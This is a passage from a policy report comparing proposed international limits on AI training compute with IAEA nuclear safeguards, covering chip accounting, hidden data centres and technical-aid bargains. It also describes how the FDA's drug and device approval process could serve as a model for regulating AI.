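The draft also prohibits some research, because better algorithms would let developers train more capable models on the same chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues believe this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, states declare their nuclear fuel-cycle research, but the protocol does not forbid it.

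Their treaty therefore resembles the IAEA in its methods much more than in its bargain. The Non-Proliferation Treaty permits civilian nuclear work and exempts five powers from its ban on weapons. The AI agreement, by contrast, would stop the most advanced civilian work and apply to the two leading powers from the start. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist and propose reaching it in stages, beginning with transparency measures.

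They also acknowledge that, even with inspections, a government that renounced the agreement might be able to build a dangerous system quickly because the chips would still be in place. If the parties dismantled both the chips and the factories, that government might need a decade or more, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI.

### 29,000 chips for 100 days

Suppose an agreement set its limit at 10^26 FLOP. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic and about half that in the more precise 16-bit arithmetic. In training it achieves less, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. A realistic rate is 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of the 16-bit maximum. The number of chips needed to reach the limit in 100 days is then:

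10^26 operations ÷ 4 × 10^14 operations per second = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ÷ 8.64 × 10^6 seconds in 100 days ≈ 29,000 chips

At launch prices these chips would cost about $1 billion, and their data centre would draw roughly 29 megawatts.

The world has far more chips than this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, of which about 16 million were probably running. If inspectors failed to account for 1 per cent of the chips sold, a cheat could use the missing 200,000 H100-equivalents for six 100-day training runs at once. One per cent of the running chips would be enough for five.

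A gap of the same percentage would hide more training runs as the stock of chips grows. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page put the growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times a year. If the stock has grown at that rate since the end of 2025, it is now about 52 million H100-equivalents, and a 1 per cent gap would hide about 18 training runs.

Nobody can currently account for the world's AI chips to within 1 per cent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database relies on company accounts, analysts and press reports, and in most of its 90 per cent confidence intervals the upper bound is about twice the lower. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. Its middle estimate, 660,000, is about 3 per cent of the chips sold worldwide and enough for 22 training runs at once. A mandatory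 register would lose track of fewer chips than export controls alone, but the improvement would have to be large.

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 145,000 H100s 100 days at the same rate. A 1 per cent gap in the 2025 stock, or 200,000 chips, could hide only one run of that size at a time. At Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP, a 100-day run needs just 290 chips, so the same gap could hide almost 700 runs at once. Accounting is therefore much more useful for preventing the very largest training runs than for enforcing a low limit.

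An AI developer can also make up for having fewer chips by training for longer, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium remains the same quantity however long a state waits. A developer could reach 10^26 FLOP with 2,900 chips in 1,000 days. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and could do it in about four days. The IAEA considers monthly visits frequent enough for separated plutonium, but a training run at such a site could start and finish between visits, so inspectors would need continuous monitoring. Scher and colleagues' cap of 16 unmonitored chips rests on the same calculation, since 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

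### How small a hidden site can be

If chips are not on the register, inspectors must find the building that contains them. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how the outward signs of a data centre change with its size. The third column of the table below shows the result of applying the rate of 4 × 10^14 operations per second to each size.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Training possible in 100 days | Outward signs if nobody hides it |
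|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Very large power and cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Cooling equipment unusual for so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP | None distinctive; the site fits in a 12-metre container |

One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every smaller one. Electricity records have a similar limit. A utility can spot a steady load of 10 megawatts, though it could also belong to a factory or a cryptocurrency mine. A load of 0.1 megawatts is hard to distinguish from those of millions of ordinary businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the satellite result comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller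 sites.

Deliberate concealment makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes the 29,000-chip example. Two of the eight proposals they compared include no measures for finding hidden sites. Some leads would have to come from whistleblowers and spies, much as nuclear inspectors rely on outside intelligence.

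### Finished models and the problem of copying

Afina and Lewis object that software spreads in a way that uranium cannot, as does the 2025 AI Frontiers essay. This objection defeats any attempt to account for finished models. An inventory can reveal that plutonium has been stolen, but it would show nothing missing after someone stole a copy of a model's weights, because the owner would still have the originals.

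A limit on training takes effect before there is a model to copy, which Scher and colleagues give as a reason to act early. Once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, governments would have to control running as well as training, which would require more intrusive checks on far more chips. Chip controls could still limit how many copies someone runs at once, but they would not stop a small group from running one.

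### Better algorithms and training after the main run

Progress in algorithms is a more serious problem for a limit on training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. If this continues, a model that takes 29,000 H100s for 100 days today will need fewer than 10,000 next year, too few for satellites to detect reliably. It will need about 1,100 in three years and about 120 in five. Chips also do roughly 40 per cent more work per watt each year, so the site will draw even less power than these numbers imply.

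Negotiators could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would bring more companies and universities under inspection and make hidden sites easier to build. They could also restrict research, as Scher and colleagues propose, but a sudden advance might come from an unexpected place. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. A training limit could work today and fail within a few years unless research slowed too. The IAEA has had decades to improve its methods, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb has changed much less.

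A limit on one large training run also does not cover much of what makes recent models capable. Developers improve a model afterwards through post-training, for example by rewarding it for solving problems, and they can let it work for longer on each question. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would limit post-training to 10^23 FLOP. Anyone could keep 16 chips without monitoring, and these would reach that limit in about six months, so enforcing it would depend partly on trust.

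A rule that counts only the main training run misses post-training, but a broader rule could cover it if inspectors can see all the work inside a company. The 2026 AI Frontiers essay suggests measuring a model's abilities before and after post-training and examining which skills the training data target. It would also have inspectors audit the jobs that use the most compute, to catch AI systems that are doing research on their successors. Post-training also makes a small hidden site with a copy of a good model more dangerous.

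### Shared hardware, secrets and private owners

The same chips train chatbots, recommend videos and help design drugs. Nuclear technology is dual-use too, but enrichment gives inspectors a physical sign, since highly enriched uranium is much closer to weapons use than ordinary reactor fuel. A chip looks the same whether it is training a model to attack computer networks or to defend them. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, so a system that monitored every large cluster would mostly cover computing used by other organisations.

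This makes a limit on training more expensive and more intrusive, but not impossible. Some proposals would restrict the speed of connections between chips. Frontier training needs many chips working closely together, so this restriction would interfere less with uses that need only a few. Checks could be light for a company that runs a small, fixed set of known programs, but would be much more burdensome for a university whose experiments change constantly.

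Inspection could also expose commercial and military secrets. An inspector who sees a company's code and experiment records may learn how to reproduce its best work. The 2026 AI Frontiers essay replies that states can already obtain much of this through hacking, bribery and staff who change jobs. That is unlikely to reassure a defence ministry or a company that spends heavily on security. Shavit's approach would reveal less, since inspectors would check records of a training run without taking the model away. But mature tools for this do not exist, so governments have to choose between starting intrusive inspections soon and waiting for more research.

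The weakest of these objections is that companies own most AI chips. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Companies also own nuclear power plants, and the IAEA deals with them through the state that signed the safeguards agreement. Five large US companies would be easier to register than thousands of small owners, provided the US government agreed.

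### What a chip count leaves out

Even if the register were perfect and every training run stayed below the limit, inspectors would know how much compute each developer had used, but not whether the resulting models were safe. Two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in their ability to find software flaws and in how readily they help someone make a pathogen, depending on their training data, their post-training and the developer's safeguards. Some large models, such as those that choose what appears in an Instagram feed, are also of little concern here.

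The 2025 AI Frontiers essay argues that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes its position in the world, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. No amount of compute separates harmless models from dangerous ones. An agency could use a compute threshold to decide which models deserve attention, but someone would still have to test a model to find out what it can do.

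## Promoting a technology while policing it

Inspectors can count plutonium or chips only in countries that let them in. The IAEA gained much of its access by offering help with nuclear technology in return. Its mandate to promote that technology is older than most of its inspection powers, and some people who want an international AI agency think it should also promote AI.

### From a fuel bank to a treaty right

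Eisenhower (1953), in *Atoms for Peace*, proposed that governments with nuclear stockpiles deposit uranium and fissile material with an international agency, which would allocate it to farming, medicine and especially electricity for "the power-starved areas of the world". Deposits would start small and reduce the stock available for bombs. Under this plan, promotion could begin before inspection, without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" that Eisenhower expected from any attempt to agree on a worldwide inspection system.

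In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes that Eisenhower's plan was also meant, in part, to legitimise nuclear technology despite its risks and to draw public attention away from its military side.

The IAEA's Statute requires the agency both to promote nuclear technology and to police its use. Article II directs it to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity", and to ensure as far as it can that its help serves no military purpose. Article III lists safeguards fifth among the agency's functions, after research, supplies, the exchange of information and the training of scientists. It also forbids the agency to attach political, economic or military conditions to its help if they conflict with the Statute. The agency was also meant to serve as a bank for nuclear material, but this role stayed small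 because governments preferred to supply one another directly.

At first, countries that received help with a reactor accepted inspections of that reactor. The Non-Proliferation Treaty greatly expanded this exchange. Countries promised not to acquire weapons and accepted full safeguards. In return, Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed countries that could help them to do so.

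*At What Cost Perfection?* describes this help, together with disarmament by the five nuclear powers, as what other countries were to receive in return for accepting the treaty. They would tolerate unequal rules on weapons, but not the "double discrimination" of unequal rules on civilian technology as well. They therefore won a very broad right to civilian nuclear technology. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) points out that this right can include enrichment and reprocessing plants. Iran has relied on it to justify acquiring technology that can also make bomb material.

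### The technical cooperation programme

A government that wants the agency's help proposes a project and explains its purpose. The agency can send experts to examine the proposal, and the Board of Governors considers whether the project is useful and feasible. Most projects provide equipment, training and expert visits. They may set up radiotherapy for cancer patients, breed hardier crops, or control insect pests by releasing males sterilised by radiation, so that the females they mate with have no offspring.

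The IAEA's technical cooperation programme depends largely on voluntary contributions. The agency's target for its Technical Cooperation Fund in 2024 was 96 million euros, about two thirds of the safeguards department's regular budget in 2020. Of the agency's 177 members, 111 paid their full share or more, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing.

The agency's help is only loosely tied to inspection. A country qualifies for projects by belonging to the agency, whether or not it has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan, which built nuclear weapons outside the treaty, has received help for decades. The board can withdraw assistance from a country that breaks its safeguards undertakings, as it did with some Iranian projects in 2007, but losing aid such as radiotherapy machines matters little to a government determined to build a bomb.

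### Does civilian help spread weapons?

India tested its first nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Canada had agreed to provide the reactor before the IAEA existed, and the agency had no right to inspect it. The test is therefore strong evidence against giving help without inspection, but it reveals little about the later treaty, under which countries accepted inspection in exchange for help.

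Iran is a more awkward case for the agency. Fuhrmann writes in *Iran's Nuclear Program* that the United States gave Iran a research reactor, enriched fuel and shielded "hot cells" when the two countries were allies. Between 1988 and 1992, Iran secretly practised extracting plutonium from pellets irradiated in that reactor. The reactor was under safeguards, yet inspectors did not learn of the experiments for about a decade.

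*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) uses data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. This held even for help that seemed innocuous, such as training scientists.

Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, asked the same question about the IAEA's own technical cooperation, which earlier studies had left out. They linked one part of it to the pursuit of nuclear weapons: help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the processes that produce reactor fuel and handle it after use. That finding is uncomfortable for the agency, but it gives no reason to end the agency's help with cancer treatment or with sterilising flies.

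A government already thinking about a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help first, so in both studies the ambition may have led to the help rather than the reverse. Fuhrmann later found that the risk was greatest when an international crisis came after the help. This partly answers the objection, because a government could hardly have requested a reactor in anticipation of a crisis it did not foresee. Miller also lists only 17 countries that sought nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2009, so a few doubtful cases can change a result even if the data contain many agreements.

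Other scholars dispute how far the danger extends. Matthew Kroenig, who took part in a published exchange with Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), has linked proliferation to a narrower category of sensitive assistance. Hymans (2011) argues that civilian cooperation may often hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons.

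Miller's own evidence concerns nuclear power. Of the 17 countries that sought nuclear weapons, seven had no nuclear power programme at the time, and five others started one only after their weapons programme. The power programme came first in Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan, but only Argentina had a working power reactor when it began seeking weapons. Another 28 countries inherited power reactors or at least began building them, and never sought weapons.

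Miller accepts that nuclear power makes a bomb technically easier but argues that it also creates political obstacles. Power stations attract the attention of inspectors and foreign intelligence services. They also make a country vulnerable to sanctions, because most reactors need fuel that only 12 countries were making when Miller wrote. A government that wants to avoid attention does better to seek weapons without power stations, as Israel, North Korea and Iraq did. In 1983 the CIA identified no weapons programme in Iraq and judged that Iraq's chances of a bomb by the 1990s depended on getting a large foreign reactor. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology, largely in secret.

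Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right because they measure different things. Miller counts power reactors, while Fuhrmann's agreements also cover research reactors and training. A country that supplies a power station keeps some control over it because the station needs fuel deliveries for decades, but it cannot take back what it has taught foreign scientists.

The offer of help also brought countries into the treaty. Gibbons's *Supply to Deny* finds that it was effective, particularly after India's test, when most major suppliers began to require customers to join non-proliferation agreements. Washington also used diplomatic messages, direct requests between national leaders, and threats, according to *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, the Arms Control Association's review of Gibbons's book. Joining did not ensure compliance, as Iraq's secret programme showed.

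### The American decision to separate the two jobs

At home, the United States eventually separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage companies to build nuclear power stations and regulate their safety. These duties conflicted because strict rules made reactors slower and more expensive to build. At hearings on emergency cooling systems that began in 1972, specialists from the commission's own laboratories questioned whether its rules were adequate. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and transferred regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a separate agency, whose work later passed to the Department of Energy.

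The IAEA has a milder form of this conflict. It does not license reactors, and counting a power station's fuel does little to delay construction. Governments that want more nuclear power also have a reason to support good inspections, because a diversion scandal would hurt the industry. The conflict shows more in the agency's priorities. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, writes that conflicting goals sometimes slow the adoption of new safeguards tools, and that it is unclear whether assistance, inspection or safety should come first. The FDA has no comparable duty to promote medicines, although company fees fund much of its drug review.

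An agency that promoted AI and tracked only chips and training runs would be in much the same position as the IAEA. If it also judged whether models were safe enough to release, it would be closer to the Atomic Energy Commission, because each unfavourable judgement would hold back the technology it was supposed to promote.

### What an AI agency could offer

*Chips for Peace*, a 2024 essay by the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe, adapts Eisenhower's idea to AI. The United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI at home and share the benefits of safe systems, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also use their control of the chip supply to stop countries outside the arrangement from undercutting it.

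Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, want an international AI body to provide technical help as the IAEA does. They regard the IAEA's combination of political and technical work as a strength and do not think the agency has lost its independence as a result. They cite 2003, when its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, contradicted the United States by telling the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

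The most recent proposal would require less of countries in return for help. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) calls for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would help governments learn to regulate AI, support common standards for testing and incident reports, and spread the gains from AI more fairly. The agency would not license every model, and the outline includes no right of inspection. Countries would receive help without having to open their data centres, so the agency would resemble the IAEA's technical cooperation programme more than the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

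If an agency did want inspection in exchange for benefits, the most valuable benefit it could offer might be compute, which would be expensive. At the H100's launch price, the 2024 target for the IAEA's Technical Cooperation Fund would buy about 3,000 chips, or 17 for each member, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. A developer would need about ten times as many chips to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days. Governments would have to give far more than they give the IAEA, or persuade the large technology companies to contribute.

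The agency could lend countries time on chips in a monitored data centre instead of sending them the hardware. If a country broke the rules, the agency could cut off its access the same day. Miller argues that dependence on imported fuel gives outsiders leverage over nuclear power programmes. Borrowed compute would give them more, since a reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel already inside it.

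Access to a model works the same way as long as the developer keeps the weights. Training engineers, like handing over weights, cannot be undone, and Fuhrmann found that the nuclear equivalent carries a risk. But a government without trained staff cannot supervise AI companies or check what an inspectorate reports, so an agency could hardly leave training out. Safety tools, such as software that finds and repairs flaws in a country's own networks, look like the least risky help to offer, though a tool that finds flaws can also help an attacker.

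### Whose cooperation benefits could buy

Nuclear suppliers had something scarce to offer, because in the 1960s no country could buy a power reactor abroad unless the seller's government agreed. AI companies already sell access to their models across much of the world, and open-weight models are free to download, so a health ministry can get a translation tool without admitting inspectors. To persuade countries to accept inspections, an AI agency would have to offer something the market does not, such as large amounts of subsidised compute or early access to models that developers are holding back.

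Even a generous offer of benefits would do little to attract the United States and China, which already have the leading AI companies. They would join, if at all, because each wanted to restrain the other. Benefits could matter more to countries that host data centres or, like Malaysia, appear to lie on smuggling routes. Inspectors looking for hidden chips would need the cooperation of many such governments, most of which have no frontier developer to protect.

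Competition between suppliers could undermine an exchange of chips for inspections. Miller cites studies finding that rival nuclear exporters lowered their standards to win customers. If buyers of American chips had to accept inspectors and buyers of Huawei's did not, some governments would choose Huawei, provided it had chips to spare.

The danger of a biased inspector is easier to deal with, because separate organisations can promote the technology and inspect it. Most nuclear assistance has passed directly between governments, while the IAEA carried out the inspections. In 1978 the United States began requiring safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear facilities as a condition of its exports, and the other main suppliers followed in 1992. Governments and companies could likewise supply compute and model access on condition that a separate inspectorate, with no aid programme of its own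 to protect, reported no violations.

The suppliers would still have their own interests. Fuhrmann notes that the United States helped Iran partly to strengthen an alliance and influence oil prices. The Arms Control Association's *Looking Back and Looking Ahead* warns of a similar temptation in a proposed nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia. The United States has never given enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons, but under this agreement it could do so after a two-year joint study.

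## How the FDA decides whether a drug or device may be sold

A company cannot legally sell a new medicine in the United States until the FDA approves it, so the company runs the tests the FDA wants, at its own expense, and hands over the results. This gives the FDA simpler leverage than the IAEA, which has to persuade governments to let its inspectors in.

### How disasters extended the FDA's powers

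In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a poisonous medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, after checking its flavour and appearance but not its toxicity. No law, including the 1906 act, required a toxicity test. Inspectors could seize the bottles only because they were mislabelled, since the word "elixir" implied that the drug contained alcohol, which it did not. If the company had called it a "solution", inspectors would have had no grounds to seize it.

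Under the 1938 law, the FDA still had to act to keep a drug off the market. A company could start selling if the agency did not reject its application within 60 days, a limit the agency could extend to 180. Seidman writes in *Protection or Overprotection in Drug Regulation?* that nobody effectively supervised tests on people.

Thalidomide exposed that second weakness. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, held up the application to sell the sedative because she thought the testing was inadequate. Meanwhile, doctors could give it out as an experimental drug without telling patients this. About 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients. Ten babies were born with deformities after their mothers took these tablets early in pregnancy.

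Congress responded in 1962 by giving the FDA control over human trials and removing the time limit, so a company now needed the FDA's approval before it could sell a drug. The new requirement to prove that a drug works came from an older dispute. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on expensive new drugs of doubtful value, and Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that Congress would have acted on the hearings without thalidomide. An article from the Cato Institute (2024) cites two drug researchers who believed that the 1962 rules would not have kept thalidomide off the American market. They may be right about the rules on sale, but the new control over trials would have made it much harder to give the drug to 20,000 people as an experiment.

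The law for devices followed in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive placed in the womb, caused serious infections and several deaths.

Companies' applications grew longer each time the FDA gained a new power. Seidman reports that one drug maker, Parke-Davis, submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938, 430 in 1958 and about 72,000, in 167 volumes, in 1968.

### From the first human dose to a decision

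Before testing a drug on people, a company sends the FDA its animal results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trials. The trials can begin if the agency does not object within 30 days. In June 2026 the FDA proposed a pilot in which companies would prepare these applications with research institutions and submit them in parts. According to the agency's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026), companies could save 6 to 12 months by sending only the manufacturing data required at this early stage.

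Trials then normally run in three phases. The success rates below come from the industry group BIO's analysis of drug programmes between 2011 and 2020.

| Stage | Main question | Typical number of people | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | What dose can people tolerate? | 20–100, often healthy volunteers | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Does the drug seem to help patients? | Up to several hundred patients | 29% |
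| Phase 3 | Do larger trials confirm the benefit and reveal less common harms? | 300–3,000 patients | 58% |
| FDA review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | None | 91% |

Multiplying these rates gives a drug entering Phase 1 about an 8 per cent chance of approval. The FDA rejects few of the drugs that reach it, because companies have already abandoned most of the failures, usually after Phase 2.

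A 2020 study in the medical journal *JAMA* put the median cost of developing a new drug at about $1 billion, close to the figure Hinton mentioned. An earlier study based on confidential company data put the average at $2.6 billion. Both estimates include the cost of failed drugs and of tying up money for years. Pivotal trials, the large studies meant to support approval, account for much of the spending. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) cites estimates of $30 million to $150 million per trial and says that bringing a drug to market easily takes more than seven years.

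Once a company applies for approval, the FDA takes up to 60 days to check that the file is complete. For a drug with a new active ingredient, it then aims to finish a standard review in ten months and a priority review in six. In 2025 it announced vouchers for drugs it considers national priorities, with a target of reviewing them in one to two months. If the agency misses a deadline, the company still has to wait for its decision.

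FDA doctors, statisticians and chemists review the company's data and often repeat its analyses, and inspectors visit factories and trial sites. The agency may consult a committee of outside experts but does not have to follow their vote. It then approves the drug for stated uses or sends the company a letter listing what is missing. Doctors may still prescribe an approved drug for other uses, and the FDA continues to monitor it.

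All this takes a large expert staff. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency was still recovering from a mass departure of employees the year before. It also lacked a permanent head. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the commissioner, Marty Makary, had resigned earlier that year and that the White House had withdrawn its choice of successor.

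### What counts as substantial evidence

By law, a company must provide "substantial evidence" that its drug works, meaning adequate and well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect claimed on its label. These studies usually assign patients at random to the drug or a comparison, keep patients and their doctors from knowing which they received, and specify in advance the main outcome to be measured and how it will be analyzed.

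A well-designed trial can still fail in practice. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) gives the example of a trial in which patients can tell from a drug's effects that they are taking it. If the trial measures how far they walk in six minutes, patients who know they are taking the drug may try harder.

The best outcomes to measure are those that matter to patients, such as survival. A company may instead use a surrogate, such as a blood test, if there is good reason to think it predicts a real benefit. The FDA approved the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2001 on the basis of blood counts, and national statistics later showed a marked fall in deaths from the disease.

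For decades the FDA generally read the 1962 law as requiring two successful trials, according to the consumer group Public Citizen. In 1997 Congress allowed it to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, and the exception slowly became common. More than half of the 49 new medicines that came to market in 2020 had a single pivotal trial, the trade publication BioPharma Dive reports. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined approvals from 2016 to 2024 and found that the most common number of supporting studies was one from 2017 onward.

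In February 2026 Makary and Vinay Prasad, then the head of the FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the new default. Draft guidance issued in June describes two ways to meet the standard. A company can combine an ordinary trial with strong evidence from other sources, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease or trials of similar approved drugs. Or it can run one highly persuasive trial, with an important outcome such as death and consistent results across groups of patients, and support it with evidence from earlier phases.

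The draft is not binding and does not change the law, but Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that it could shift the burden of justifying a second trial from the company to the FDA. Lawyers interviewed in STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs* were unsure whether the agency could abandon the two-trial standard altogether. One of them, Patricia Zettler, noted that critics already thought the FDA accepted single trials too often. Al-Faruque's *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026) reports that former senior officials objected to how the FDA had developed and announced the policy.

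Even one conventional trial may be impossible for treatments designed for a handful of patients with a rare genetic disease. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes separate draft guidance for these cases. Makary and Prasad had proposed in 2025 that the FDA could accept proof that a treatment had corrected the known biological fault and that patients had improved.

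### Medical devices and the 510(k) route

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I includes bandages and tongue depressors, and most of its products need no review before sale. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, such as powered wheelchairs and many scanners. Class III, about a tenth of device types, includes pacemakers, heart valves and other products that sustain life or could do serious harm.

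A Class III device normally needs pre-market approval (PMA). The manufacturer must give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually with data from clinical trials. Most Class II devices take the much easier 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. A device without a predicate can take a third route, De Novo, if its risks are low or moderate.

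The two main routes for devices involve very different amounts of work. In a 1996 case, the US Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of about 1,200 hours on a PMA review and about 20 on a 510(k) review. The agency clears around 3,000 devices a year through 510(k) and grants only a few dozen new PMAs.

Congress created the 510(k) route because thousands of devices were already in use in 1976, and it would have been unfair to let them stay on sale while requiring full trials for a nearly identical competitor. But many of those older devices had never been reviewed for safety and effectiveness, so equivalence to one of them proves little about whether a new device is safe and effective.

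A cleared device can also serve as the predicate for the next, so small differences can build up. The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, an all-metal hip implant, in 2005 without a clinical trial. The company recalled it in 2010 because too many had failed. Researchers later traced the implant's chain of predicates through 95 devices over more than five decades. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded that the 510(k) process could not establish safety and effectiveness and recommended replacing it. The FDA still uses the process, including for most AI medical devices.

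### Why a veto produces evidence

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, calls the agency's system for drugs "approval regulation." *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines this as a regime in which a firm must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step. On this view, the regulator's power to refuse matters more for the evidence it leads firms to produce than for the products it blocks.

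If companies could decide for themselves when to sell a product, they would stop testing once they expected the launch to be profitable. The FDA usually requires more evidence, so they keep testing. The agency can also dictate how companies run their trials, because it can refuse results from poorly run trials. Most of the cost of regulation therefore comes from the experiments done before the FDA decides.

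Companies also have a reason to be honest with the FDA because they need it to approve their future drugs. This applies even to rich firms, since patents make new medicines more profitable than old ones. A company that conceals a result risks slower and more sceptical reviews for years. A fine is a weaker deterrent if the company can treat it as a business expense.

Without a regulator, buyers would have trouble getting the same information. Seidman points out that patients rely on doctors to choose their medicines, while doctors neither take the drugs nor pay for them. One doctor sees too few patients to tell a weak drug from a useless one, and learns about new products mostly from manufacturers. In Latin American markets with looser rules, the same manufacturers made broader claims for their drugs and gave less information about the hazards. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA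 for AI* (2024) counts producing this information among the FDA's main achievements, since companies had little reason to find out how their drugs worked until they had to in order to sell them.

Medicine meets the theory's conditions unusually well. A drug is a distinct molecule with a known sponsor, and a company can hardly hide a trial that involves hospitals and hundreds of patients. Reviewers also know many of the likely harms in advance, such as liver damage, and can measure how often they occur. Insurers reinforce the FDA's veto because they rarely pay for unapproved products. Carpenter and Ezell stress that regulation helped create some of these conditions, for instance by requiring companies to register experimental drugs.

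An AI rule that only required companies to publish safety tests would therefore lack the FDA's main source of leverage, because a company could publish a poor result, or a poorly designed test, and release the model anyway.

### Two ways to be wrong

The FDA can mistakenly approve a drug that does not work or does more harm than good. It can also reject or delay a good drug, leaving patients who would have benefited without it. The public is more likely to notice the first mistake, because people harmed by a bad drug are easier to identify than people a delayed drug would have saved.

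The two risks can be weighed with a simple formula. Suppose that approving a good drug brings a benefit B, approving a bad one does harm H, and refusing does neither. If p is the probability that the drug is good, approval pays on average when:

p × B > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > H ÷ (B + H)

If the possible harm equals the possible benefit, the FDA should approve any drug that is more likely good than bad. If the harm is nine times as large as the benefit (H = 9B), it should require a 90 per cent probability that the drug is good. If the benefit is nine times as large as the harm, 10 per cent is enough. The formula leaves out the option of asking for another trial, which makes sense when the better information is worth more than the time the trial takes.

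This helps to explain the argument over whether the FDA should require one trial or two. Trials are conventionally designed so that a useless drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing by luck. If it has to pass two independent trials, the chance falls to about 6 in 10,000 (Prasad and Makary).

But those figures describe useless drugs, and the FDA needs to know how likely it is that a drug which has passed works. Suppose a working drug has a 90 per cent chance of passing each trial. If only one candidate in ten works, a single success raises the probability that the drug works from 10 to 80 per cent, which is too low for a drug with H = 9B. A second success raises it to over 99 per cent. If half of all candidates work, one success raises it to 97 per cent. Requiring a second trial also means rejecting more working drugs, since the share that fail at least one trial rises from 10 to 19 per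 cent.

Prasad and Makary argue, in effect, that modern drugs start with better odds of working because companies understand the biology and can measure a drug's effect on it. BIO's finding that 58 per cent of drugs get through Phase 3 gives them some support, since far fewer would if only a tenth of those entering it worked. But the companies developing those drugs often expected to need two trials. If one is enough, they may bring forward weaker drugs, which would lower the starting odds. The draft guidance allows for this by warning that the usual 2.5 per cent limit may be too lenient for one trial when a drug's prospects are poor.

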